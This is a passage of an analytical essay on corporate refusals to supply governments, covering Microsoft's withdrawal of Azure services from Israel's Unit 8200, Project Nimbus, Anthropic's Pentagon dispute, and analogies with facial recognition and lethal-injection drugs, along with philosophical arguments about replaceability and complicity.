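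Before the project, the unit's own servers held the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. With Azure, it could store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". The unit usually kept the audio for about a month, and longer if officers needed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. The military also transcribed and translated the intercepted material, then checked it against its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes, according to an Associated Press report carried in Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*.

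Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that officers had used the archive to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Another officer said it supplied an excuse to arrest people when there wasn't a good enough reason.

According to the leaked documents, by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Smaller amounts were stored in Ireland and Israel. It is unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft. The Guardian later put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would be about 140 million hours at the same recording quality.

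### What Microsoft confirmed

Microsoft (2025) had announced in May that it and an outside firm had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Nine days after the August investigation appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again.

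On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The company had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had read only Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and never the customer's files. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

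Microsoft's findings contradicted the Israeli army's account. After the August investigation appeared, an army spokesperson had told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never helped the army store or process data.

Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged. The table separates what Microsoft has confirmed from what journalists have reported from their sources.

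| Question | Microsoft | Reporters' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in the Netherlands | The ministry used it; no amount given | Up to 8,000 terabytes of calls |
| AI services | The ministry used some, and Microsoft disabled them | Transcription and translation of intercepted material |
| Contents of the files | Reviewers did not look | Calls of millions of civilians |
| Use in airstrikes | No evidence of harm found in May 2025; not covered in the later findings | Officers used the archive to plan strikes |
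| Where the data went | Cites public reports of a planned move to a competitor | Out of the Netherlands in early August, with Amazon's cloud as the planned destination |

Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior managers also worried that some employees in Israel had not told headquarters all they knew about Unit 8200's work. Several of the employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists. A supplier can refuse only the uses it knows about, and the people best placed to notice them may have had divided loyalties.

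Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry. It still sells software and professional, cloud and AI services, including language translation, and it helps defend Israel's networks. Because Microsoft doesn't read its customers' files, it could easily miss another army unit using one of the remaining subscriptions for the same purpose.

### Why the service was easy to replace

The Guardian's account of the move appears in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Sources familiar with the transfer said it took place in early August, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army answered the Guardian's questions.

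Microsoft also stored some Israeli military data in Israel, so recordings that left the Netherlands may have stayed with the company. The unit could also have moved them to its own machines or directly to Amazon. Smith did not say whether the storage he disabled in September still held any calls.

If the sources are right, the unit was reacting to the newspaper stories, since Microsoft had not yet refused anything. Microsoft told the ministry about the cut-off only in the week before Smith's announcement, so the unit had about six weeks to prepare. Copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week at 100 gigabits a second and about ten weeks at 10 gigabits a second. The unit could have moved the data within days if it had a very fast connection or took only part of the archive.

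Recordings are easy to move because an audio file is the same on any company's disks. When the Pentagon changed language models, it had to test how each new one behaved, but recordings don't need such testing. The unit could even have managed without much of the archive. If it normally keeps calls for a month, it could start recording onto a new cloud and rebuild a typical month's worth in 30 days, though it would lose older calls saved for particular investigations.

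Speech processing is also widely available. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google & Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression* quotes an intelligence source on talks about moving to the public cloud. The source's superiors pointed out that the cloud companies already had good speech-to-text tools, so the army didn't need to develop its own. The army was already using AWS at the time.

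The unit could also have bought its own hardware. Eight thousand terabytes would fit on 400 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, not counting backups. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers and processors would have been significantly cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft. By that account, the unit used Azure because Sariel was enthusiastic about the cloud.

The analysis built around the recordings would have been harder to move. Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit daily to build a separate, customised area of Azure that officers could use from their own bases. On another cloud, engineers would have had to rebuild the search tools, the access permissions and any links to other databases. A new transcription service might also have made more mistakes with Palestinian dialects, causing analysts to miss calls they would have found with the old one.

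The original project gives a rough idea of how long a second version might take to build. Sariel met Nadella in late 2021, and The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* dates the storage of calls on Azure from 2022, so the first version took about a year at most. The second should take less time because the unit already knew what it wanted, but the unit would also have to reproduce three years of improvements. There is no public account of whether the unit's analysis stopped during the move, or for how long.

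### What reporters have found since

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian published a second investigation, into Amazon and Rolling Stone, an Israeli army department that keeps records on Palestinians' families, property, work permits and checkpoint crossings. In early 2024 the department uploaded 3.5 million photographs to AWS to use Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition service. According to GreatReporter's *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), Rolling Stone had started moving its databases to Amazon in 2023, into a segregated area that both sides called a "walled garden". A military source said the department meant to move everything, including confidential intelligence, but the reporters could not confirm that it did.

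These transfers happened more than a year before Microsoft's refusal and involved a different department, so we cannot infer from them where Unit 8200's recordings went. But they make the reported plan more believable, because Amazon was already storing sensitive Israeli intelligence on a large scale. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly established where the recordings were.

Amazon said in response to the new investigation that it had no "visibility" into what customers do on its cloud, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon*. The army declined to discuss services related to operational needs.

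### Project Nimbus and the right to withdraw

Amazon may not have been free to refuse the unit. It works for the Israeli state under Project Nimbus, a cloud contract reportedly worth $1.2 billion that Amazon and Google won in 2021. NDTV reported at the time that the two companies had beaten Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, and would build data centres that kept the information inside Israel.

The defence ministry and the army are both Nimbus customers. The Intercept (2024) found a procurement document that requires two state-owned weapons manufacturers to use Amazon and Google for cloud computing. Google has played down the military side of the contract, saying in a statement quoted in KQED's *Protesting Project Nimbus* that Nimbus was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". The reports about Amazon's walled garden are hard to reconcile with that description, at least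 for Amazon's share of the work.

The Guardian obtained Israeli Finance Ministry documents about the deal, including a finalised version of the contract, according to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. Under the reported terms, Amazon and Google may not suspend or restrict Israel's access to their services, even if Israel breaks their acceptable use rules. A company that withdrew could face financial penalties and legal action.

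Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that employees or shareholders might push Google or Amazon to withdraw over human-rights abuses in the occupied territories, according to Dnews' *Μυστικό κώδικα με Google και Amazon υπέγραψε το Ισραήλ*, a Greek account of the leak. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry also warned that French and German laws on corporate supply chains could lead to court orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check how broad its ban on withdrawal is or what exceptions apply.

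A supplier on ordinary terms can reconsider whether to continue whenever it learns something new about the customer. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Amazon and Google committed in 2021 to remain suppliers for the length of the contract, whatever their managers came to think later. They did so two years before the war in Gaza, when they could not know how the army would want to use their services.

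Suppose a cloud company earns $100 million a year from a government. After a scandal, serving that government costs the company $120 million a year in lost customers and departing staff. If the contract had a year left and no exit penalty, the company would leave, because staying would lose it $20 million. But if leaving carried a $50 million penalty, staying would be cheaper. The company would then leave only if the scandal cost it more than $150 million, so campaigners would have to do another $30 million of damage.

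La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian* notes that Amazon barred police from using Rekognition in June 2020 and extended the ban indefinitely the next year. If the reports about Nimbus are accurate, Amazon has given up the right to impose such a ban on the Israeli army.

The penalties make withdrawal expensive, but Amazon and Google still run the data centres and could physically cut Israel off. Lawfare calls such powers "kill switches" and treats Microsoft's decision as an example of a company using one. Withdrawal cost Microsoft little because it served the ministry under its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had also bid for the Nimbus contract and went to court after losing the tender, but later dropped its appeal, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*.

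### Whether the refusal changed more than the data's address

Microsoft's refusal may only have made the unit change cloud companies. The unit had reportedly chosen where to move the recordings before Microsoft refused, Amazon could store them just as well, and Nimbus would have made it costly for Amazon to object. Globes warned that the block was liable to harm Israel's national security, but it gave no example of lost intelligence and did not consider that the unit might continue its work elsewhere.

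On a more favourable reading, Microsoft made the unit's work harder, set a public standard and exposed the programme. Reporters and their sources deserve most of the credit for the exposure, but Microsoft confirmed part of the story despite the army's denial. Because it had access to its own billing records, it could do so with more authority than anonymous sources.

Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance, and the new step was enforcing that ban against an army at war. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) calls this the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. If the withdrawal had set a standard for the industry, we would expect other suppliers to start asking similar questions about their own customers. Amazon's reply in November 2026, that it cannot see what customers do, suggests that it had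 not.

Microsoft is tightening the checks it makes before signing national-security contracts and reviewing how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances. It has also opened an anonymous channel for staff to report suspected misuse. The head of its Israeli business left in 2026 after an internal investigation, according to The Decoder. These measures may make Microsoft quicker to refuse next time, but they don't restrict a customer that has moved to Amazon.

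On the public evidence, the pessimistic reading is more likely to be right about the surveillance itself. Daily records of how many calls the unit stored, transcribed and searched from July to December 2025 could overturn that judgement. A long drop after early August would mean that the transfer disrupted the surveillance, and a further drop after 25 September would mean that Microsoft's refusal added to the disruption. If the numbers barely changed, the unit lost little beyond what it spent on the transfer.

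Israel is unlikely to release those records, but Microsoft and Amazon have billing data that could settle part of the question. Microsoft's data would show when the unit's files left the storage in the Netherlands and how much storage the unit was still using when the company disabled it. Amazon's data would show whether a similar amount arrived there. In May 2026 the digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings. The five-page summary that followed in June gave neither the amount of data nor the date it left.

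## What refusal achieves when the use goes ahead

Microsoft's refusal probably did little to stop Unit 8200's surveillance, but when the company explained its decision, it confirmed part of a story that the Israeli army had denied. Critics of the argument about willing suppliers can object that it ignores effects like this and treats stopping the use as the only thing a refusal can achieve. A government that finds another supplier may still have to wait, pay more or use a worse model. The public may learn about a use that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The willing supplier may come under pressure to set its own limits, and courts and legislators may gain evidence they can act on.

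### Delay, price and quality

A refusal delays the use because the government has to approve and test a replacement. Suppose the interior ministry wants its surveillance tool for an election ten months away. A seven-month delay leaves it with three months of surveillance before the vote. If the ministry plans to read messages indefinitely, the refusal only makes it start seven months later.

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude and kept using it in the meantime. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and still supporting the bombing campaign in Iran. A deeply embedded model takes longer to replace, but the delay does the customer little harm if the developer can't switch the model off.

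A refusal can also raise the price by removing a competitor. Suppose three firms could build the ministry's tool, at costs of $60 million, $100 million and $150 million, and the ministry buys from the lowest bidder. The first firm can charge just under $100 million, because the second can't match that price without losing money. If the first firm refuses, the second can charge just under $150 million, so the ministry pays about $50 million more. If a dozen firms had similar costs, one refusal would barely change the price.

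Outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon paid more in 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon did not say how much it was paying the eight firms it cleared in May, and some had yet to sign formal contracts.

Governments can offer developers concessions as well as money. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" with all the companies. A source familiar with Nvidia's agreement said it included language about civil liberties and constitutional rights, though the Pentagon has to respect those anyway. Michael also said that the dispute with Anthropic had made the department want more suppliers. If the department keeps those additional suppliers, Anthropic's refusal will have weakened the bargaining position of every developer that deals with the Pentagon later.

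The drop in quality can be large for some work, as Anthropic's lead in building exploits showed, but it doesn't always protect the people affected. Suppose the ministry scans ten million innocent messages. The best model wrongly flags one in a thousand, or 10,000 messages, and the willing supplier's model flags three in a thousand, or 30,000. The refusal has protected people if the police find the weaker tool useless and abandon it, but if they act on every flag, the refusal has exposed the senders of another 20,000 messages to suspicion.

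### Publicity and evidence for the courts

A developer that refuses in public usually has to say what it is refusing. Few outsiders would have known that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare if the two had not disagreed publicly. By contrast, The Intercept had to sue to obtain the contracts that four developers signed in July 2025, and the government blacked out much of the text.

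The Pentagon evidently disliked the publicity. It cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" in its records as a reason for designating the company a supply-chain risk, according to the March ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the publicity covered only what the Pentagon wanted permission to do. Anthropic could not reveal what the Pentagon was doing with Claude on classified networks because it could not see that activity.

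The dispute also produced a lawsuit, which put private emails, Michael's memo and sworn declarations on the public record. Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and retired military leaders filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Before the final hearing, Lawfare explained that both sides wanted a decision based on the court papers. Judge Rita Lin therefore ruled without a trial at which lawyers could have questioned Michael or Amodei.

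This record mostly concerns how the government treated a supplier. Lin wrote in March that the court would not decide whether the Pentagon or a private company should judge which uses of AI are safe, because that was a public policy question. Congress could decide it, and could use the emails and declarations as evidence. A law against AI-assisted mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, so a refusal could achieve more by helping to bring about such a law than by withholding one company's model.

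### How customers reacted

Consumers responded within a day of OpenAI announcing its Pentagon agreement on Friday 27 February 2026. On Saturday, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Lee was writing for Sensor Tower, which collected the data.

Sensor Tower figures in Republic World (2026) show that ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude's rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775% on Saturday, the day Claude became the most popular iPhone app.

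The effect on ChatGPT may have been smaller than these percentages suggest. None of the reports gives the number of people who deleted the app, and if few people normally delete it each day, even a large percentage rise could be a small share of its users. The two daily falls left Sunday's downloads about 17% below Friday's. Downloads had grown 14% just before the announcement, and if that was Friday's growth, Sunday's total was only about 6% below Thursday's.

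Claude's rise also had other causes. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's store before Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI also announced its deal late on Friday, so Claude's gain that day was probably due more to Amodei's public refusal on Thursday or to Trump's ban. Still, the two apps moved sharply in opposite directions over one weekend, which is good evidence that some customers rewarded the refusal, though it is unclear how many stayed.

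### Revenue, lost business and the stock-market listing

Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast before the dispute came to a head. Its run rate, which projects current sales over a full year, was over $19 billion by 3 March 2026, up from roughly $14 billion a few weeks earlier and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's sources credited strong adoption of Anthropic's models and products.

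Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the ban. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter, $16.96 billion in the third and $33.24 billion over the first nine months of 2026, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Revenue therefore grew by about 145% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss.

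We can't tell from these totals how the refusal affected sales. A company can lose business over a dispute and still grow if demand is rising fast enough. Anthropic had other troubles with the government. In June, export restrictions led it to temporarily disable two of its models for all customers, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

In court filings in March, Anthropic's executives estimated the damage. The table gives the amounts reported in Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*.

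| Business at risk or lost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annual revenue from current and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million |
| Expected sales through a partner that chose a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project | Over $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| A paused contract | $15 million |
| A financial-technology customer's reduced contract | $5 million |
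| Possible loss of revenue in 2026 across the whole company | "Multiple billions" |

The specific items come to about $450 million if none overlap, or a little over 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Some of that money would have arrived over several years, and customers may have regained confidence. A lawyer for Anthropic gave the court a wider range for the 2026 loss, from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts.

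The larger estimate was a forecast that assumed the government's measures would stand, but Lin blocked the broadest of them on 26 March. Anthropic was also trying to persuade her that it faced serious harm. In November it was still claiming billions in lost business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account of the dispute, stresses that the figure is the company's own and that no court has awarded it.

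Most of these losses followed from the government's punishment. If the Pentagon had simply bought another model, Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon revenue, but banks and drug companies would have had little reason to hesitate. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares. A company of this kind can therefore afford to lose the contract, but it might not be able to afford a refusal that frightens commercial customers.

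*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Investors still bought 980 million shares, which Anthropic priced at $83 each on 18 November, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $79.4 billion of that, before fees, went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders.

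Anthropic's shares closed at about $97.17 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion on its outstanding shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Refusing the Pentagon did not shut the company out of the stock market, but nobody knows what it would have been worth without the dispute. Potential investors discussed valuations of up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered their estimates after a briefing on the company's finances and again after technology shares fell sharply. A modest gain or loss from the refusal would be impossible to detect among changes that large.

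### Pressure on the willing supplier

When one developer publicly refuses, critics can compare the willing supplier with it. OpenAI had to explain why it had signed an agreement days after a competitor had refused one on principle, and it revised the agreement's wording in early March.

The timing suggests that the backlash influenced the revision. Anthropic's refusal probably made the backlash stronger, but OpenAI would have had some critics anyway. The backlash put pressure only on OpenAI, which had millions of consumers to lose. xAI had accepted any lawful use, and there is no public sign that it later added limits. As long as xAI's model is adequate for a use, OpenAI's limits don't prevent that use.

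In the week the Pentagon named its eight suppliers, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified work, the Los Angeles Times reports. They argued that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge because the work is classified. That is a reason to refuse all classified work rather than set narrower limits, since staff cannot check whether the customer is keeping to them.

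The letter had no visible effect. Google was among the eight companies named that Friday, and it did not reply to the newspaper's request for comment. In 2018, by contrast, Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees signed a petition against it. By 2026 Google had dropped its pledge not to build weapons, so employees could no longer accuse it of breaking the pledge by taking military work.

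OpenAI's staff may have influenced its July principles through the listening sessions, but the company continued to supply the Pentagon.

### "If we do not supply it, someone else will"

A developer that supplies a contested use can point to its willing competitors as an excuse. Laid out in premises, the excuse is:

1. If we refuse, another firm will supply the use.
2. The outcome will then be no better than if we had supplied it.
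3. Supplying is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.

If all three premises are true, supplying is not wrong. The claim about leverage supports only the prediction that another firm will step in. We can accept that prediction and still think the outcomes would differ, or that a supplier is responsible for more than the difference it makes.

Even the prediction that another developer will supply the tool is often less certain than it sounds. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, but any buyer has a reason to say that in a negotiation. If nine other suppliers each have an independent 80% chance of refusing, there is a 13% chance that the tenth supplier's refusal will stop the use. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit listed ignoring small chances as a common mistake in moral arithmetic. If the ministry's tool would expose a million people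 to surveillance, a 13% chance of stopping it is worth as much, on average, as sparing 130,000 people for certain. If one competitor is sure to supply the tool, the chance is zero and this argument fails.

The replacement may also do the job differently. A weaker model could make the tool less useful or cause more wrongful arrests. A competitor with fewer scruples might help the ministry extend the tool to journalists, while a more cautious one might insist on warrants. The excuse holds only if the outcome would be at least as bad after a refusal, and a developer can't show that just by naming a competitor.

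In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined a case in which the replacement would clearly be worse. George is a chemist with poor health, a young family and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

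Utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever has the best overall consequences, seems to require George to take the job, because his family would gain and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams expected many readers to doubt this answer. He thought that each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, and that utilitarianism treats George as equally responsible for what the other chemist would do. It would require George to give up a commitment central to his life because of somebody else's plans.

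The usual objection is that George keeps his integrity while other people suffer for it. If the zealous chemist's work leads to a thousand more deaths, the victims have reason to wish George had taken the job. Williams's point is also harder to apply to a company, which has no life of its own and may have adopted its principles for marketing reasons. It applies better to the engineers, who would have to build the surveillance tool themselves.

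Jonathan Glover accepted that consequences matter a great deal but doubted that people who say "it makes no difference" have counted them properly. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has obviously harmed somebody. So each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even though no one could detect his effect on any one bowl.

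Glover's example counters a developer's excuse that its part is small. Suppose 100 firms each supply a hundredth of the computing power for the ministry's tool, and the ministry can't replace any of them. A firm that withdraws makes the tool 1% smaller, which is a real difference even if nobody notices it. The example helps less when a competitor would immediately replace the missing share. If another bandit were waiting to take any bean the first one left, the villagers would be just as hungry.

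Parfit considered harms that would happen whatever any one person did. In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit therefore held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone makes no difference.

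That principle fits a ministry with three current suppliers, each able to run the whole tool. Any one could leave without affecting the surveillance, but the ministry would lose the tool if all three left, so none can escape blame by pointing to the other two. The principle fits less well when one firm supplies the tool and a competitor is ready to take over. The competitor has not yet done anything, so there is no set of harmful acts for the first firm's act to belong to. Anyone who blames the sole supplier has to argue, as Williams did, that it is responsible for its own conduct.

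Everyday judgements about complicity support that view. A getaway driver who knowingly helps with a robbery can't excuse himself by proving that the robbers had a second driver ready. But complicity requires a wrong, so this reply doesn't apply if the use is legitimate. A supplier's responsibility also depends on what it knew or should have known. An engineer who spends a year adapting a model to read private messages is more involved than a company that sold the ministry a translation service that officials secretly used for the same purpose.

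### Influence from inside

A supplier may argue more convincingly that staying lets it restrain the customer. Anthropic's two bans applied from when the Pentagon began using its government models in March 2025. For months the Pentagon appeared not to object, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A company that had refused all military work would have had no such policy for the Pentagon to accept.

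A developer's claim that supplying the government gives it influence fits badly with the claim that somebody else would supply the model anyway. If the government can easily replace a supplier, it can also ignore the supplier's advice or demand that it drop its limits. The developer might reply that its model is better than the alternatives, or that switching would take the government months. Either answer admits that the replacement is imperfect, which weakens the excuse that somebody else would supply the model. The supplier must also be willing to leave if the government breaks its limits, because an official who knows it will always stay has little reason to listen.

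### The same prediction on both sides

Developers rely on replaceability only when it suits them. OpenAI has justified military work partly by its worry that democracies will go without AI while authoritarian states use it freely. That worry makes sense only if refusals can deny a democracy something it needs, so a company that was sure a competitor would supply the Pentagon would have no reason to worry.

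Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Those firms could switch to Chinese models that are only months behind. If that made it acceptable to supply them, Anthropic could have kept the money. It evidently thought that delaying them, or not helping them itself, was worth the lost revenue.

Being replaceable can also give a developer a reason to refuse. Amodei told Michael during their negotiations that he would respect a decision that Anthropic was not the right supplier. As long as the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, Anthropic could keep its two bans without leaving the armed forces short of AI they needed. A competitor could justify taking the contract by making the same prediction, that the Pentagon would get a model from somebody. The two companies would still disagree about whether the use is wrong,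 or about how much their own part in it matters.

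## What would make a joint refusal hold

In other industries, groups of suppliers have tried to stop a government practice by all refusing to supply it. In June 2020 three large technology companies stopped offering facial recognition to US police, but this barely affected the police. From about 2010 drug makers tried to keep their products out of US executions, and their refusal left some states unable to execute anyone for years.

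### Facial recognition for police

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of a face with a database and lists the closest matches. In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for a year. The next day Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

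None of the three was an important supplier to the police. Microsoft said it already did not sell to US police departments, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Departments that used the technology mostly bought it from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, or from Clearview AI, a New York start-up that had copied billions of photographs from websites, and these companies kept selling it.

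Clearview claimed about 2,400 US law-enforcement customers in 2020 and more than 3,100 by early 2022. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches. These are the company's own figures, and some of the agencies may only have tried the service. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found heavy use, counting about 63,000 searches by six federal law-enforcement agencies between October 2019 and March 2022.

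A state law restricted Clearview more than its competitors' refusals did. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting a person's faceprint, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview for breaking that law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to serve any customer in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

### Drugs for executions

In 2010 most US executions used three drugs: the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. Hospira was the only US maker of thiopental. It had planned to resume production at a plant in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would reach an execution chamber. Hospira couldn't give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making thiopental.

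Some states bought thiopental from a wholesaler that shared premises with a London driving school, until Britain restricted exports. Many states then switched to pentobarbital, another anaesthetic. The Danish company Lundbeck, the only approved US supplier of the injectable form, began checking every order in July 2011. Buyers had to promise not to resell the drug, and Lundbeck turned away prisons in states with the death penalty.

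In December 2011 the European Union began requiring permits to export both anaesthetics, so that governments could stop shipments meant for executions. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, put similar controls on seven drugs in May 2016. Reprieve, a British campaign group that had lobbied manufacturers for years, announced that every company with US approval to make a potential execution drug, more than 20 in all, had now blocked sales for that purpose.

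The Death Penalty Information Center, a US research group, records these numbers of executions:

| Year | United States | Texas | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 46 | 17 | 29 |
| 2016 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 2025 | 47 | 5 | 42 |

Executions fell by more than half between 2010 and 2016, but the drug shortage probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Texas could get pentobarbital throughout, and its executions fell as steeply as those elsewhere. The national total had already nearly halved between 1999 and 2009, before the refusals, and juries were imposing far fewer death sentences.

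The effect is much clearer in individual states. South Carolina's drugs expired in 2013, and it executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. Ohio has executed nobody since July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, worried that manufacturers would stop selling medicines to the state if prisons used their drugs for executions. In 2013 Missouri planned an execution with propofol, a common hospital anaesthetic made mostly in Europe. Missouri's governor called it off after doctors warned that the European Union might restrict exports to every US hospital.

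Other states found substitutes. Florida, Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona switched to the sedative midazolam. In 2014 an Arizona prisoner took nearly two hours to die after 15 doses of midazolam and a painkiller. Texas, Missouri and Georgia bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not need approval for each product. States passed laws to hide these suppliers' names.

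The federal government used pentobarbital to execute 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. Reporters later identified Absolute Standards, a small chemical company in Connecticut, as the likely source of the active ingredient. In January 2024 Alabama became the first state to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas. Three large gas companies said they would not supply nitrogen for executions, but nitrogen makes up 78% of the air and many firms sell it.

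### Why the drug makers' refusal had more effect

Only a few companies were approved to make each drug, and a new manufacturer would have needed years to qualify. Police could choose among dozens of facial recognition products and didn't need a regulator's permission to buy one.

Drug makers could also control resale. When Nevada obtained midazolam made by Alvogen for an execution in 2018, the company went to court and a judge stopped the state from using it. These controls sometimes failed. In 2017, McKesson, a distributor, accused Arkansas of buying a Pfizer drug under false pretences, but the state used it in four executions.

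The law restricted suppliers that might otherwise have sold drugs for executions. The European permit rule covered every exporter, including any that had no objection to capital punishment. In 2012, a US federal court ordered regulators to keep out foreign thiopental because they had not approved it.

The drug makers also gave up very little money by refusing, since a few dozen executions a year make a tiny market and a scandal could damage their sales to hospitals. But a compounding pharmacy that a state had promised to keep anonymous faced little risk of scandal and could charge a great deal. Indiana's governor said in 2025 that a dose of pentobarbital could cost the state $300,000.

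A closed frontier model resembles thiopental in 2010, because few companies can make one and the developer can control who gets it. But a military contract worth $200 million is much harder to give up than sales to a prison. Drugs also expire, while a copy of a model on a government server keeps working. An open-weight model is more like nitrogen, since anyone with the equipment can get it.

### Common limits and conditional pledges

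Developers could try to match the drug makers' near-unanimity by publishing the same limits, so that a customer refused by one would be less likely to find another that is willing. If all the leading developers banned mass surveillance in the same words, customers and reporters could see at once when one of them weakened its ban.

The wording of a joint refusal would have to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. For example, developers could promise not to let customers use their models to profile anyone not named in a warrant. A government lawyer would find that harder to reinterpret than a ban on "mass surveillance". But a shared limit doesn't bind a developer that declines to adopt it, and xAI has already agreed to any lawful use.

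Another problem is that each firm may fear being the only one to refuse. An assurance contract addresses this with a pledge that binds nobody until every firm has signed. The economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed such contracts for public goods in 1989, and people have since used them to raise money for projects that go ahead only if enough people contribute.

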